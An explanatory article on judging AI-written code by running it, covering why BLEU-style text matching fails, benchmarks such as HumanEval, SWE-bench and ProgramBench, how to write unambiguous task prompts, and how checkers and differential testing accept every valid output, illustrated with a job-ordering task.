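# Judging AI-written code by running it: prompts, tests and repeated runs

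## From matching text to running the program

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well language models write software. Each task has a prompt, which describes the desired program in ordinary language and includes anything else the model gets to see. The model responds with the text of a program, and the benchmark needs a rule for judging it. Through the 2010s, the usual rule was to compare that text with a solution written by a person. Most benchmarks now run the program and check what it does.

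### Why comparing text goes wrong

Here are two Python functions that return the largest number in a list.

```python
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The two versions return the same result for any non-empty list of whole numbers, so someone who only calls the function cannot tell which one they have. Suppose a benchmark's author wrote the short version as the reference solution (a program known or assumed to be correct) and a model wrote the long one.

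Exact match, the strictest text comparison, scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over all problems. The long version scores 0, and the short version would too if the model had renamed `xs` to `numbers`.

BLEU is more forgiving. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed it for machine translation. It counts how many words of the candidate text, and how many runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the formula for code:

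$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log \frac{C_{\text{clip},n}}{C_{\text{total},n}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{total},n}$ is the number of $n$-word sequences in the generated code. $C_{\text{clip},n}$ is the number of those that also appear in the reference, counting a repeated sequence at most as many times as it appears there. The weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the generated code is at least as long as the reference and less than 1 if it is shorter, which stops a model from scoring well by producing only a few words that are likely to match.

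If every name, bracket and symbol counts as a word, the long function has 27 words, of which 8 match the reference, along with 5 of its 26 pairs, 4 of its 25 triples and 3 of its 24 runs of four. Its BLEU score is about 0.18. Changing `max` to `min` in the reference produces a function that returns the smallest number, which is wrong for almost every list. But 10 of its 11 words still match, along with 8 of its 10 pairs, 6 of its 9 triples and 4 of its 8 runs of four, so it scores about 0.70, nearly four times as high as the long function, which is correct.

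There was good evidence for using the method on translation. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, reported correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between BLEU and human judges for translations into English from four languages. But a single wrong character can stop a program from working, whereas a translation with one wrong word is usually still mostly right. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) gives the example of two Python snippets that differ only in a colon. The texts are nearly identical, but one of them may not run.

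### The turn to tests

Researchers kept using BLEU for code anyway. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) tabulates how papers on code generation measured their results. Of the nine papers it lists from 2016 to 2020, eight reported BLEU and the other ran the code instead.

Running the output was already an established way to score generated database queries. For longer, general-purpose programs, an important early case is *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which credited a 2018 dataset called NAPS as its inspiration. *SPoC* asked a system to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line English description of a program, into C++. Its data held about 27 programs for each of 677 contest problems, most of them presumably doing the same thing with different code. The paper also gives a smaller example of the problem with comparing text. If the reference line is `if (b == true)` and the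 model writes `if (b)`, where `b` is a true-or-false value, a text comparison marks down a line that behaves identically. *SPoC* therefore judged programs by running them. The system could try its candidates on a few public tests, but its final program also had to pass hidden tests, which the system never saw.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper by Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, made this the standard approach for language models. It introduced a model called Codex and a dataset for measuring it called HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Each consists of the first line of a Python function, a short description of what the function should do (often with an example or two), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large share of the public code on GitHub,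 where solutions to existing contest problems were easy to find. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data is called contamination.

Chen and colleagues credited Kulal's group for the use of tests and added that programmers themselves usually accept new code once it passes tests. To check BLEU as a measure of correctness, they used it to score every program that the largest Codex model wrote for HumanEval against the reference solutions, then plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

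Later work found much the same. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used 945 short tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and found that BLEU scores barely differed between programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give an example in which a model was asked to join the strings "a", "b" and "c" into one. It answered with `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and has "b" in place of "c", but still scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU.

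Some evidence does support text-based scores. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* reports a correlation of 0.92 between average pass rates and CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the grammatical structure of two programs and the way data moves through them. The averages probably rise together because models that write better code also write code that looks more like the reference. But the same work found considerable overlap between the CodeBLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions, so a single program's score is weak evidence of whether it works. Text-based scores can be unreliable even for comparing models. On the Stack Overflow tasks, Wang and colleagues found that these scores did not rank models quite as test results did, and that CodeBLEU in particular looked unsuitable for short snippets.

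Evtikhiev and Sokolov still expected text metrics to remain in use, for three reasons. First, someone has to write tests for every new language and type of problem, which takes a lot of labour. Second, weak models pass so few tests that the results may not distinguish between them. Third, pass-or-fail results don't show how close a program came to being correct. A program that should delete the empty entries from a table, but also deletes the zeros, gets the same failing result as one that never attempted the job. The second reason matters much less now that models have improved. The third is still relevant, and Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, still compute CodeBLEU, but only to estimate how close an attempt came to a valid solution. They use tests to judge whether the program is correct.

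### One evaluation, step by step

A small task can show the whole procedure, and it is the running example from here on. The prompt asks for a command-line program that reads pairs of the form "A B", one pair to a line, each meaning that job A comes before job B. The program must print all the jobs in an order that respects every pair. One test might supply this input:

```
build test
build docs
test release
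docs release
```

A correct program may print either `build, test, docs, release` or `build, docs, test, release`, since no pair sets the order of `test` and `docs`.

1. The harness, which is the software that sets up the task and records the result, sends the prompt to the model. It keeps the hidden tests back.
2. The model returns text. The harness extracts the program from it, dropping any surrounding explanation, and saves it as a file.
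3. The harness places the file in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that keeps a faulty or malicious program from damaging the machine or reaching the network.
4. For each test, the harness starts the program, feeds it the input and captures what it prints. A program that crashes or runs past the time limit fails the test.
5. An oracle decides whether the output is correct. "Oracle" is the general word for whatever makes this decision. It can be a stored output, a reference program that receives the same input, or a checker, meaning a small program that decides whether an output is valid. The job-ordering task calls for a checker: it confirms that every job appears exactly once and that A stands before B for every pair.
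6. The harness records a pass if the program got every test right. One bad output is enough for a fail.

Those six steps make up one run, an independent attempt by a model at a task that yields one program and one result. A second run with the same prompt can yield a different program and result. Chen and colleagues estimated that their largest Codex model would pass three sample HumanEval problems in one attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, respectively. The most common summary score, pass@1, is the average of this probability over all the tasks in a benchmark. In 2021, Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model OpenAI had released the year before, solved none of the problems.

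The verdict is only as reliable as the tests. Some wrong programs will pass if the tests are weak. On the input above, for example, a program that prints each job name the first time it appears will output build, test, docs, release and look correct, though it ignores the ordering. Some correct programs will fail if the tests are too strict and demand details the prompt leaves open. A test that compares against a stored output with docs before test would reject half of the valid answers here.

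### Functions, whole programs and repositories

The job-ordering task asks for a whole program whose only input and output are text. Most of APPS, a 2021 collection of 10,000 contest-style problems, has this form. Because the tests consist of inputs and outputs, they do not depend on the programming language, so Nogueira and colleagues could evaluate the same kind of task in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust.

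HumanEval tasks require only a single function. The test is a few lines of code that call the function with some arguments and compare the returned value with the expected one. The prompt therefore has to specify the function's name and arguments so that the test can call it. These tasks are easy to write and quick to run, but the solutions are often only a few lines long and depend on no other code.

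Professional programmers spend much of their time changing software that already exists. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from that work. On GitHub, users report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests". From about 93,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects, the researchers kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then discarded every case that would not install and run properly, which left 2,294 tasks.

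In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The model must produce a patch, a file specifying which lines to change. The developers' own patches, which serve as reference solutions, change about 33 lines on average, so finding where to make the change is a large part of the problem.

To get tests, Jimenez and colleagues ran the test files from the pull request twice, once before applying the developers' fix and once after it. Two groups of tests matter for the result:

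- Tests that failed before the fix and passed after it (FAIL_TO_PASS). They show whether a patch resolves the issue. Every task has at least one.
- Tests that passed both times (PASS_TO_PASS). They show whether a patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 of these.

A model's patch counts as a solution only if every test in both groups passes, and a test that produces no result counts as failed. Both groups are needed because a model could pass the second without changing anything, and could pass the first by removing the feature that contained the bug.

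The evaluation works like the one for the job-ordering program but takes more preparation. The harness restores the project to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the harness tries once to repair its formatting. If the patch still does not apply, the model scores zero on that task.

In 2023 the models could not explore the project themselves. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its patch from those. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Today the system being tested is usually an agent, a model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and try again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets access to the repository and the issue, investigates and makes its changes, and then the tests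 run. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5%, according to a June 2026 table in R&D World (2026). The same model scores 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The task sets differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 1.96%, and OpenAI has since found faults in the tasks of both newer sets, but the gap is still very large. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists further versions of the format for Java and other languages, for issues that include images, and for adding new features.

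### Who uses the scores

Buyers compare models on such benchmarks, and they increasingly consider cost as well as score. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Franzen (2026) suggested in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the most useful figure for engineering teams was probably $6.72, the model's average cost per task at one setting on a test called FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 is cheaper per word but cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score.

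Laboratories also use the scores to make decisions about release. OpenAI published the Verified subset in August 2024 as part of the work on its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its own models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of what the framework then called "Medium" risk from model autonomy. A later version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A benchmark that understates a model's ability could therefore lead the company to judge the model below a threshold it has in fact reached. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns more generally that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the safety case for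 a model.

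## Writing prompts that many different programs can satisfy

A test is fair only if the model had the information needed to pass it. In the job-ordering task, that information comes only from the prompt, so the prompt must specify every behaviour that the tests check and should leave the rest open. If it omits a tested behaviour, a program may fail only because it handles that case differently from the way the test's writer expected. Unnecessary requirements rule out programs that would have done the job.

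Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give a definition of an ambiguous prompt. A prompt $R$ is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, $I$ and $I'$, that call for different outputs on some input $x$:

$$\exists\, I, I' \in \mathbb{I}(R),\ \exists\, x:\quad F_I(x) \neq F_{I'}(x)$$

Here, $\mathbb{I}(R)$ is the set of plausible readings of $R$, and $F_I(x)$ is the correct output for input $x$ under reading $I$. One example asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the function could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or drop every number that repeats and return 1, 3, 5.

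In the job-ordering task, a single reading allows several outputs, so $F_I(x)$ has to be redefined as the set of all outputs that reading $I$ accepts. `build, test, docs, release` and `build, docs, test, release` are in the same set, so the prompt isn't ambiguous just because programs can print either. It would be ambiguous if "A B" could mean either that A comes first or that B does.

### What to fix and what to leave open

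The prompt must specify how the harness will run the code. This means giving the language, file name and input source for a whole program, or the name and arguments for a single function. *Turbulence* (Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson, 2023) gave the function name in every prompt and failed any program that used a different one. GPT-4 still used a different name in 0.24% of its responses at the default setting. In a repository task, the prompt has to name any new module, class or function that the hidden tests import, since a model can't predict the names the developers chose.

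Small details of input and output format can determine whether code passes its tests. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) collected prompts from beginning programmers. Some students asked for a function to "output" a value, which could mean printing it or returning it. The tests checked only the returned value, and the model the students used tended to print. Other prompts failed because they had "aspen" where the tests required "Aspen".

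The prompt also needs to specify what the program should do when the input has no valid answer, how large the input can get, and how long the program may run.

The prompt can leave the algorithm, the internal names and the division into functions to the model, because tests that check only output can't detect them. A program that ignores an instruction such as "use depth-first search" still passes if its output is correct. If speed matters, a time limit on large inputs enforces it and still lets the model choose the method.

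Honarvar and colleagues suggest that a prompt writer either state a doubtful point precisely or keep it out of the tests. One of their prompts asks for the sum of the even numbers between two positions in a list, "both inclusive". They could have left those two words out and tested only lists with odd numbers at both positions, so that either reading gives the same sum. Stating the point is usually better if a user would care about it, because otherwise the tests don't check whether the program gets it right.

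### The job-ordering prompt, sentence by sentence

A vague version of the prompt might be "Write a program that puts jobs in order according to their dependencies." An experienced programmer would understand the aim but would have to invent most of the details. The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is an adequate version.

| Sentence in the prompt | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Write a Python 3 program, `order.py`, that uses only the standard library, reads standard input and writes to standard output. | How the harness runs the program. Without this, a model might write a function, or a program that expects a file name. |
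| Each input line has the form `A B`, two job names with one space between them, and means that job A comes before job B. | The direction of the pairs. "A B" could just as well mean that A depends on B, which would reverse every order. |
| Job names consist of lower-case letters. There are between 1 and 100,000 lines, and the same line may occur more than once. | Empty input, unusual characters and repeated pairs. |
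| Print every job exactly once, one per line, so that A is above B for every pair. | The output format, and what makes an order correct. |
| If several orders meet this condition, print any one of them. | Ties. The model needn't look for a hidden rule, and the author has promised to accept every valid order. |
| If no order meets it, print only `CYCLE` and exit with status 0. | What to do when the pairs contradict each other. |
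| A line that names the same job twice counts as a cycle. | Whether `build build` is an error or just a line to ignore. |
| The program must finish within 10 seconds. | Efficiency. Trying every order is hopeless, since 20 jobs already have about 2.4 quintillion. |

The sentence about cycles matters most. Suppose the input is `build test` followed by `test build`. No order satisfies both lines, and the vague prompt doesn't specify what to do in that case. One program might print nothing, another might print a partial list, and a third might stop with an error message. All of these are defensible, so a test that accepts only one would be unfair.

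The author could instead promise that the input never contains a cycle. That is fair as long as no test input contains one, but the task then no longer measures whether a program can detect cycles. "Report an error if there is a cycle" doesn't specify the wording of the message, whether it goes to standard output or standard error, or the exit status. The version in the table specifies all three, and it puts `CYCLE` in capitals so that nobody can mistake it for the name of a job.

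Requiring alphabetical order wherever the pairs leave a choice makes sense if users want the same output every time. With this rule, every input without a cycle has exactly one right answer, so the harness can compare the output with a stored text. If users don't need the same output every time, the rule only saves the tester some work, and it changes the task. Many programs that do what the user needs would fail, and the usual algorithms would need an extra step.

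The finished prompt doesn't mention graphs or any method of sorting them. A program can pass by repeatedly printing a job with no remaining prerequisites and crossing it off, or by following each chain of pairs to its end and building the list backwards. The author could also add the four-line example from the previous section, along with one valid output, but should repeat next to it that other orders are allowed, or a model might try to infer why `test` came before `docs`.

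### Where prompts come from

Writing prompts specially for a benchmark gives the author the most control. The author can match every sentence to a test, and a new problem is unlikely to have a published solution. But people who already know what they mean often don't notice what they have left out. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 prompts in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified, although their authors wrote them from scratch and reviewed them. Short prompts are especially vulnerable to omissions because they tend to state each requirement only once.

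In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing requirements by deleting one from each prompt and leaving the tests unchanged. On HumanEval, where descriptions average only 231 characters, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 9.7 percentage points lower after the deletion. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, their scores fell by only 4.0 and 1.5 points, respectively. A contest problem usually has a full description, a list of limits, an input and output format and several worked examples, so a model can often recover a missing requirement from another part of the text.

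Contest problems therefore make good raw material for tasks like job ordering. However, the problems may be in the model's training data (contamination), so an evaluator may need ones published after the model was trained. Contest problems are also self-contained puzzles, unlike most programming work.

Akli and colleagues also argue that detailed contest prompts can mislead a model, because some programs became correct when the wording became vaguer. Their counts are weak evidence for this. With the vaguer wording, the ten models each newly solved an average of 41 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and 69 problems improved for two or more models. About 58 problems would have done so if each model's improvements had been spread randomly across the problems.

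Repository issues describe what real users and developers wanted, and they come with the project's own tests. But people write issues for readers who already know the project and can ask questions. According to *UTBoost* (2025), many of the original SWE-bench issues were underspecified, which is one reason OpenAI had 93 developers screen tasks for the Verified subset. An issue can also reveal too much. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches, in which about a third of the issues contained the complete solution. Those tasks mostly measure whether a model can copy a fix into the right place.

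Users' opening requests to coding agents usually contain less information than benchmark prompts. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real sessions with the problem statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added at most incidental details, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark prompts contained so little. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite 381 of the benchmark tasks to match real requests in style and mix of information, and kept the original tests. Across seven models, the solve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it led the third-place model by only half a point, which is within the variation between runs.

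Kim and colleagues also found that, for bug fixes, saying what the program should do instead raised the success rate by 8 points. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. Few real users mention the desired behaviour, so a benchmark that supplies it will overstate how well an agent handles everyday requests.

Using realistic prompts with the old tests can be unfair, because the tests may check for details that were in the longer issue but not in the short request. Part of the 6.4-point drop could therefore come from reasonable guesses that fail the tests. Short requests need tests that check only what the user would insist on. Real requests are also hard to share. Kim and colleagues note that CursorBench, which draws its prompts from real coding sessions, is closed, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

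### Several wordings for the same task

Most benchmarks have one prompt per task, so they don't separate whether a model can solve the problem from whether it understands this particular description. Babe and colleagues point to a HumanEval prompt about two groups of *n* cars that drive towards each other on an infinite road and pass through one another undamaged. The function has to return the number of collisions, which is simply $n^2$. A model that fails may be unable to write the function or may just have misunderstood the description.

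*StudentEval* separates the two by collecting many descriptions of each problem. Eighty students who had completed one Python course worked on a pool of 48 problems. For each problem, a student saw the first line of the function and a few tests, but no description, so an expert's wording couldn't influence theirs. The student wrote a description, Codex turned it into a program and the tests ran immediately. If the program failed, the student could try again. This produced 1,749 prompts, with an average of 36 and at least 14 per problem. Two experienced teachers then read the failing prompts and removed 74 whose writers seemed to have misunderstood the problem.

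The wording of a prompt greatly affected how often the generated code was correct. One problem asks for a function that turns numbers into letters and starts a new string at every −1. One student's description produced a correct program in 80% of attempts and another student's never did, although a person could follow both. Wording also changed how models compared. On HumanEval, whose prompts were written by experts, the small model Phi-1 scored 51%, close to Code Llama 34B's 53%. On prompts that students had got to work after several attempts, Phi-1 scored 36% and Code Llama 34B scored 65%.

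Even successful prompts could lead to programs that behaved differently. Babe and colleagues had one model, StarCoderBase, answer each prompt many times, ran the resulting programs on the test inputs and counted how many different sets of outputs they produced. Prompts that had worked on a student's first attempt led to 1.9 different functions on average, and those that had worked after several attempts led to 2.2. These are minimum counts, because programs that agree on three or four inputs can still differ on others. One successful prompt, which led to seven functions, asks for every other letter of a word to be a capital, starting with the first letter if the word has an odd number of letters and with the second if the number is even. It doesn't say whether the remaining letters should become lower-case. Some of the variety probably came from StarCoderBase's mistakes, so a high count is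 a reason to reread a prompt but doesn't prove that it is ambiguous.

*Turbulence* instead keeps the wording and changes the problem slightly. Honarvar and colleagues wrote 60 templates with blanks for values such as list positions, and filled each in 100 ways. They asked five models every question five times at each of two randomness settings, which gave 300,000 responses. In one template, the task is to sum the first *p* positive multiples of a number. At the less random setting, a small Code Llama model was right all five times when *p* was 51 and wrong all five times when it was 56.

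The researchers called a template a "consistent failure" if the model got at least one response right but failed at least one variant in all five attempts. At the default setting, GPT-4 had the fewest of these, 21 among the 60 templates, and the larger of two Code Llama models had the most, 50. The researchers took such failures as a sign that the models had not learned to solve the problem in general. For weaker models, the cause may often be bad luck. A model that solves every variant half the time has about a 96% chance of failing at least one of 100 variants five times in a row, compared with only about 3% for a model that succeeds 80% of the time. The finding is therefore more convincing for GPT-4, which got 82% of its responses right at that setting. Honarvar and colleagues say that more rounds would give stronger evidence.

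Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that wording matters, though much of it tested older models. *Code Roulette* compares the text of programs, not their behaviour, so it is not much help here. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing a description with an equivalent one changed the output of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in nearly half of cases and changed whether it was correct in 28%. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) tried variations of each prompt, starting with those closest to the original, until the model's program behaved differently. On more complex tasks, smaller changes to the prompt were enough to change the program's behaviour. The four models tested included Codex and Llama 2, so the distances are weak evidence about current systems.

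Other experiments make the prompt less clear instead of just rephrasing it. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) used ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete versions of HumanEval and of another set of short Python problems, and *From Failing to Passing* (2026) gives the resulting drop in pass@1 as 20–40%. Yang and colleagues found an average drop of 7.2 percentage points with ambiguous prompts. Such figures partly measure whether the model guessed what the original author wanted. For example, one HumanEval task is to return the product of a number's odd digits, but Yang and colleagues' vaguer version has only "the product of the digits". Most programmers would multiply all the digits, and their code would fail the original tests.

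Kim and colleagues' results suggest that for recent models, missing information in a prompt matters more than its style. When they changed only the style, for example from formal to casual, the effects were small and varied between models. A benchmark should still include several wordings of at least some tasks, preferably written by people who haven't read each other's versions, and run the same tests on the code produced from each. All the wordings of a task should together count as one task in the final score, or a problem with ten descriptions would weigh ten times as much as a problem with one.

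### Testing a prompt before use

An author can find most gaps before any model's score depends on the prompt:

1. List everything the tests check and find the sentence in the prompt that settles it. If there isn't one, add the sentence or remove the test.
2. Ask someone who has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution to write the program. Honarvar and colleagues had two experienced programmers solve one version of every template, which led them to reword several and to fix several bugs in their tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also includes a blind re-implementation among its checks.
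3. Collect several programs from different models and look for inputs on which they disagree. Yang and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-4 programs gave different test results 14% of the time for clear HumanEval prompts and 28% for ambiguous ones. For job ordering, it is the checker's verdicts that should agree, since valid outputs can differ.
4. Have reviewers compare the prompt with the hidden tests, without showing them the reference solution. Someone who has seen one solution can easily mistake its choices for requirements.
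5. Rewrite the prompt and repeat the checks, or discard the task.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used language models for much of this work. In their benchmark, an agent has to make 20 changes to a project in a row, and they needed thousands of prompts, which they call specifications. Claude models wrote most of them from the developers' new tests, with commit messages and issues as background, and never saw the developers' code. The models were instructed to name everything the tests call, to describe "WHAT is required, not HOW", and to add nothing that the tests don't check.

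Two models then tried to solve the candidate tasks from the text and the existing code, with up to 16 attempts per task between them. Both models failed every attempt at 20.1% of the tasks that ended up in the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta kept these tasks because the developers' own code passed the tests and model reviewers judged the text adequate. A successful blind attempt can show that a prompt is sufficient, but failed attempts don't show that it is insufficient, because the task may just be hard.

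The audit used three reviewers from different model families: GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each saw the specification, the existing code and the hidden tests, but not the developers' solution. The reviewers judged whether a competent engineer would learn from the specification all the required behaviour that the tests depend on, without having the internal design dictated. All three had to accept exactly the same text, so a rewrite that satisfied one reviewer also went back to the other two.

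The reviewers unanimously accepted 4,989 of 6,688 specifications (74.6%) in the first round. GPT-5.6 rejected 21.5% and GLM-5.2 only 10.6%, so a single reviewer's verdict would have depended heavily on which model it was. Models rewrote most of the rejected specifications using the reviewers' lists of missing details, and Cuadron and Gupta discarded the 62 that remained in dispute.

Cuadron and Gupta disclose two main limits. First, the models that wrote and reviewed the specifications had all seen the hidden tests, so the text and the tests are not independent. A reviewer that knows what a test expects may read a missing detail into the text. Second, no human-labelled sample yet shows how often the reviewers are right, although Cuadron and Gupta have prepared a human review of 80 specifications. That review is worth having because when Yang and colleagues asked models whether prompts were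 ambiguous, about half of the prompts the models flagged were actually clear. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025 and judged the text without seeing any tests, so the current reviewers may do much better.

Another weakness comes from writing the prompt to fit the tests. If a test requires the exact wording of an error message, the writer will put that wording in the prompt, and all three reviewers can accept it. The prompt is then fair, but it excludes programs that any user would be happy with. Someone still has to decide whether the test should require that wording.

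## Checking behaviour when more than one answer is right

The job-ordering prompt allows any order that respects every pair, so the tests have to accept all such orders. Take the pairs `a b` and `c d`. Four jobs can stand in 24 orders. Half of those put a before b, and half of that half also put c before d, which leaves six:

```
a b c d     a c b d     a c d b
c a b d     c a d b     c d a b
```

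A test that compares against one stored output rejects five of the six valid orders. Storing all six would fix this test, but the approach soon becomes impractical, since ten unconnected pairs have about 2.4 quadrillion valid orders. The test's author needs another kind of oracle. Oracles range from a stored text that permits a single output to a script that only checks for an effect on a web page.

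### Stored outputs and looser comparisons

The author makes a stored output by running the reference solution on a test input and saving what it prints. The harness later compares the program's output with that text, character by character. This comparison is quick and easy to inspect, and it suits inputs for which the prompt allows only one exact output. For example, if the pairs contradict each other, the only right output is `CYCLE`. For other inputs, a correct program can fail the comparison because of a space at the end of a line.

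Normalising both texts before comparing them removes differences that don't matter. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of contest problems with rebuilt tests, lists eight ready-made comparisons. One splits the text at spaces and line breaks and compares only the pieces. Another ignores whether YES is in capitals. Three are for decimal numbers and allow an error of $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-9}$. Python prints 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so a program that adds up prices could easily fail an exact comparison.

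If the prompt leaves the order of the lines open, the harness can sort both outputs before comparing them. This would be a bad mistake for job ordering, because all 24 orders look the same once sorted, and a program that ignores the pairs would pass. Ignoring spaces is just as risky when the output is Python code, where indentation changes the meaning.

### Checkers

A checker tests the output against the conditions in the prompt instead of against another output. For job ordering it takes a few lines:

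```
check(pairs, output, has_cycle):
    if has_cycle:
        accept if output is the single line CYCLE, otherwise reject
    jobs = every name that occurs in pairs
    reject unless output lists each of jobs exactly once and nothing else
    for each pair (A, B):
        reject if A is not above B
    accept
```

The value of `has_cycle` comes from the author, who knows which inputs contain a cycle, or from the reference solution. The harness checks the exit status and the time limit separately.

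Finding a valid order takes an algorithm, but checking one only means looking at each pair, so this checker is simpler than the programs it judges. Not all checkers are. If the task is to find any one shortest route, the checker can confirm that a route is possible, but it needs the best length from a reference solution to confirm that no shorter route exists.

A checker is the natural choice when several outputs are right and the author can state what makes them right. It can miss any requirement the author forgot to state. Without the "exactly once" line, for example, a program might pass by printing the whole list twice. The author can test the checker for such gaps. On the pairs `a b` and `c d`, it should accept six of the 24 orders of the four jobs and reject the other 18, along with any output that has a missing, repeated or invented job.

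### How contest datasets do it

Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces have several right answers. Their example is topological sorting, the textbook name for the job-ordering problem. An older dataset, CodeContests, had no checkers for such problems. To measure the harm, they ran the dataset's tests on 1.72 million programs with known verdicts, which contestants had submitted to 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs.

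Besides missing checkers, invalid test inputs were another cause. CodeContests created many of its test inputs by altering existing ones, and about a third of its inputs broke the rules of their problem. For example, if a job-ordering problem guarantees that the pairs contain no cycle but an altered input contains one, that input has no right answer, and a correct program may crash or print nonsense.

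In *CodeContests+*, language models write up to three small programs for each problem:

- A generator produces inputs. It takes settings such as size and type, and the model also supplies about 20 commands that run it with different settings, from tiny cases to very large ones. The same command always gives the same input.
- A validator confirms that an input obeys the problem's rules. If it finds a violation, the error report goes back to the model that wrote the generator.
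- A checker judges the output. For problems with a single answer, the model just picks one of the ready-made comparisons.

In the new dataset, nearly twice as many problems had tests that were accurate both in accepting correct programs and in rejecting wrong ones. The dataset changed both the inputs and the checkers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Wang and colleagues found that most faults in model-written checkers cause them to reject correct answers. They test each checker on the sample answer from the problem statement, but this misses a checker that accepts the sample and rejects every other valid answer. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a step in which a model reviews the checker and repairs any errors it finds. *CodeHacker* (2026) has a model search for outputs that the checker misjudges, and adds each one it finds to the prompt for the next version of the checker.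 This seems the better approach, because it tests the checker on more than the sample answer.

### Comparing with a reference program

In differential testing, the harness generates inputs, runs the model's program and a reference program on each, and compares the results. It needs no stored answers, so it can easily test thousands of inputs. But a direct comparison still rejects correct answers that differ from the reference program's, just as a stored output would. For job ordering, the harness should therefore compare only whether both programs print `CYCLE`, and pass any orders to the checker.

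The method works best when the only goal is to match existing software. It can't reveal an error that both programs share, and if the reference has a bug, a program without that bug fails the test.

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 200 such jobs. An agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write a program that behaves identically. The originals range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The agent has no internet access and can use any programming language.

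Another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with access to the source code, wrote the tests. It ran the original on varied inputs, turned the observed behaviour into tests, tracked which lines of source code the tests reached, and added more for the lines they missed. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that look only at the exit status, which cut the average share of tests a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. Yang and colleagues then discarded every remaining test that a dummy program passed and every test that the original did not pass reliably.

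The result was 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. On a sample of 100 projects, they ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. A test can run a line without checking what it did, so this figure measures how much of the code the tests run more than how well they check it.

These tests place no limits on the program's design. Agents used the original's language in only half of their attempts. Among attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the originals. But the agent has to reproduce the original's output, including details that perhaps no user cares about. Yang and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that the agent can always run the original to see its output.

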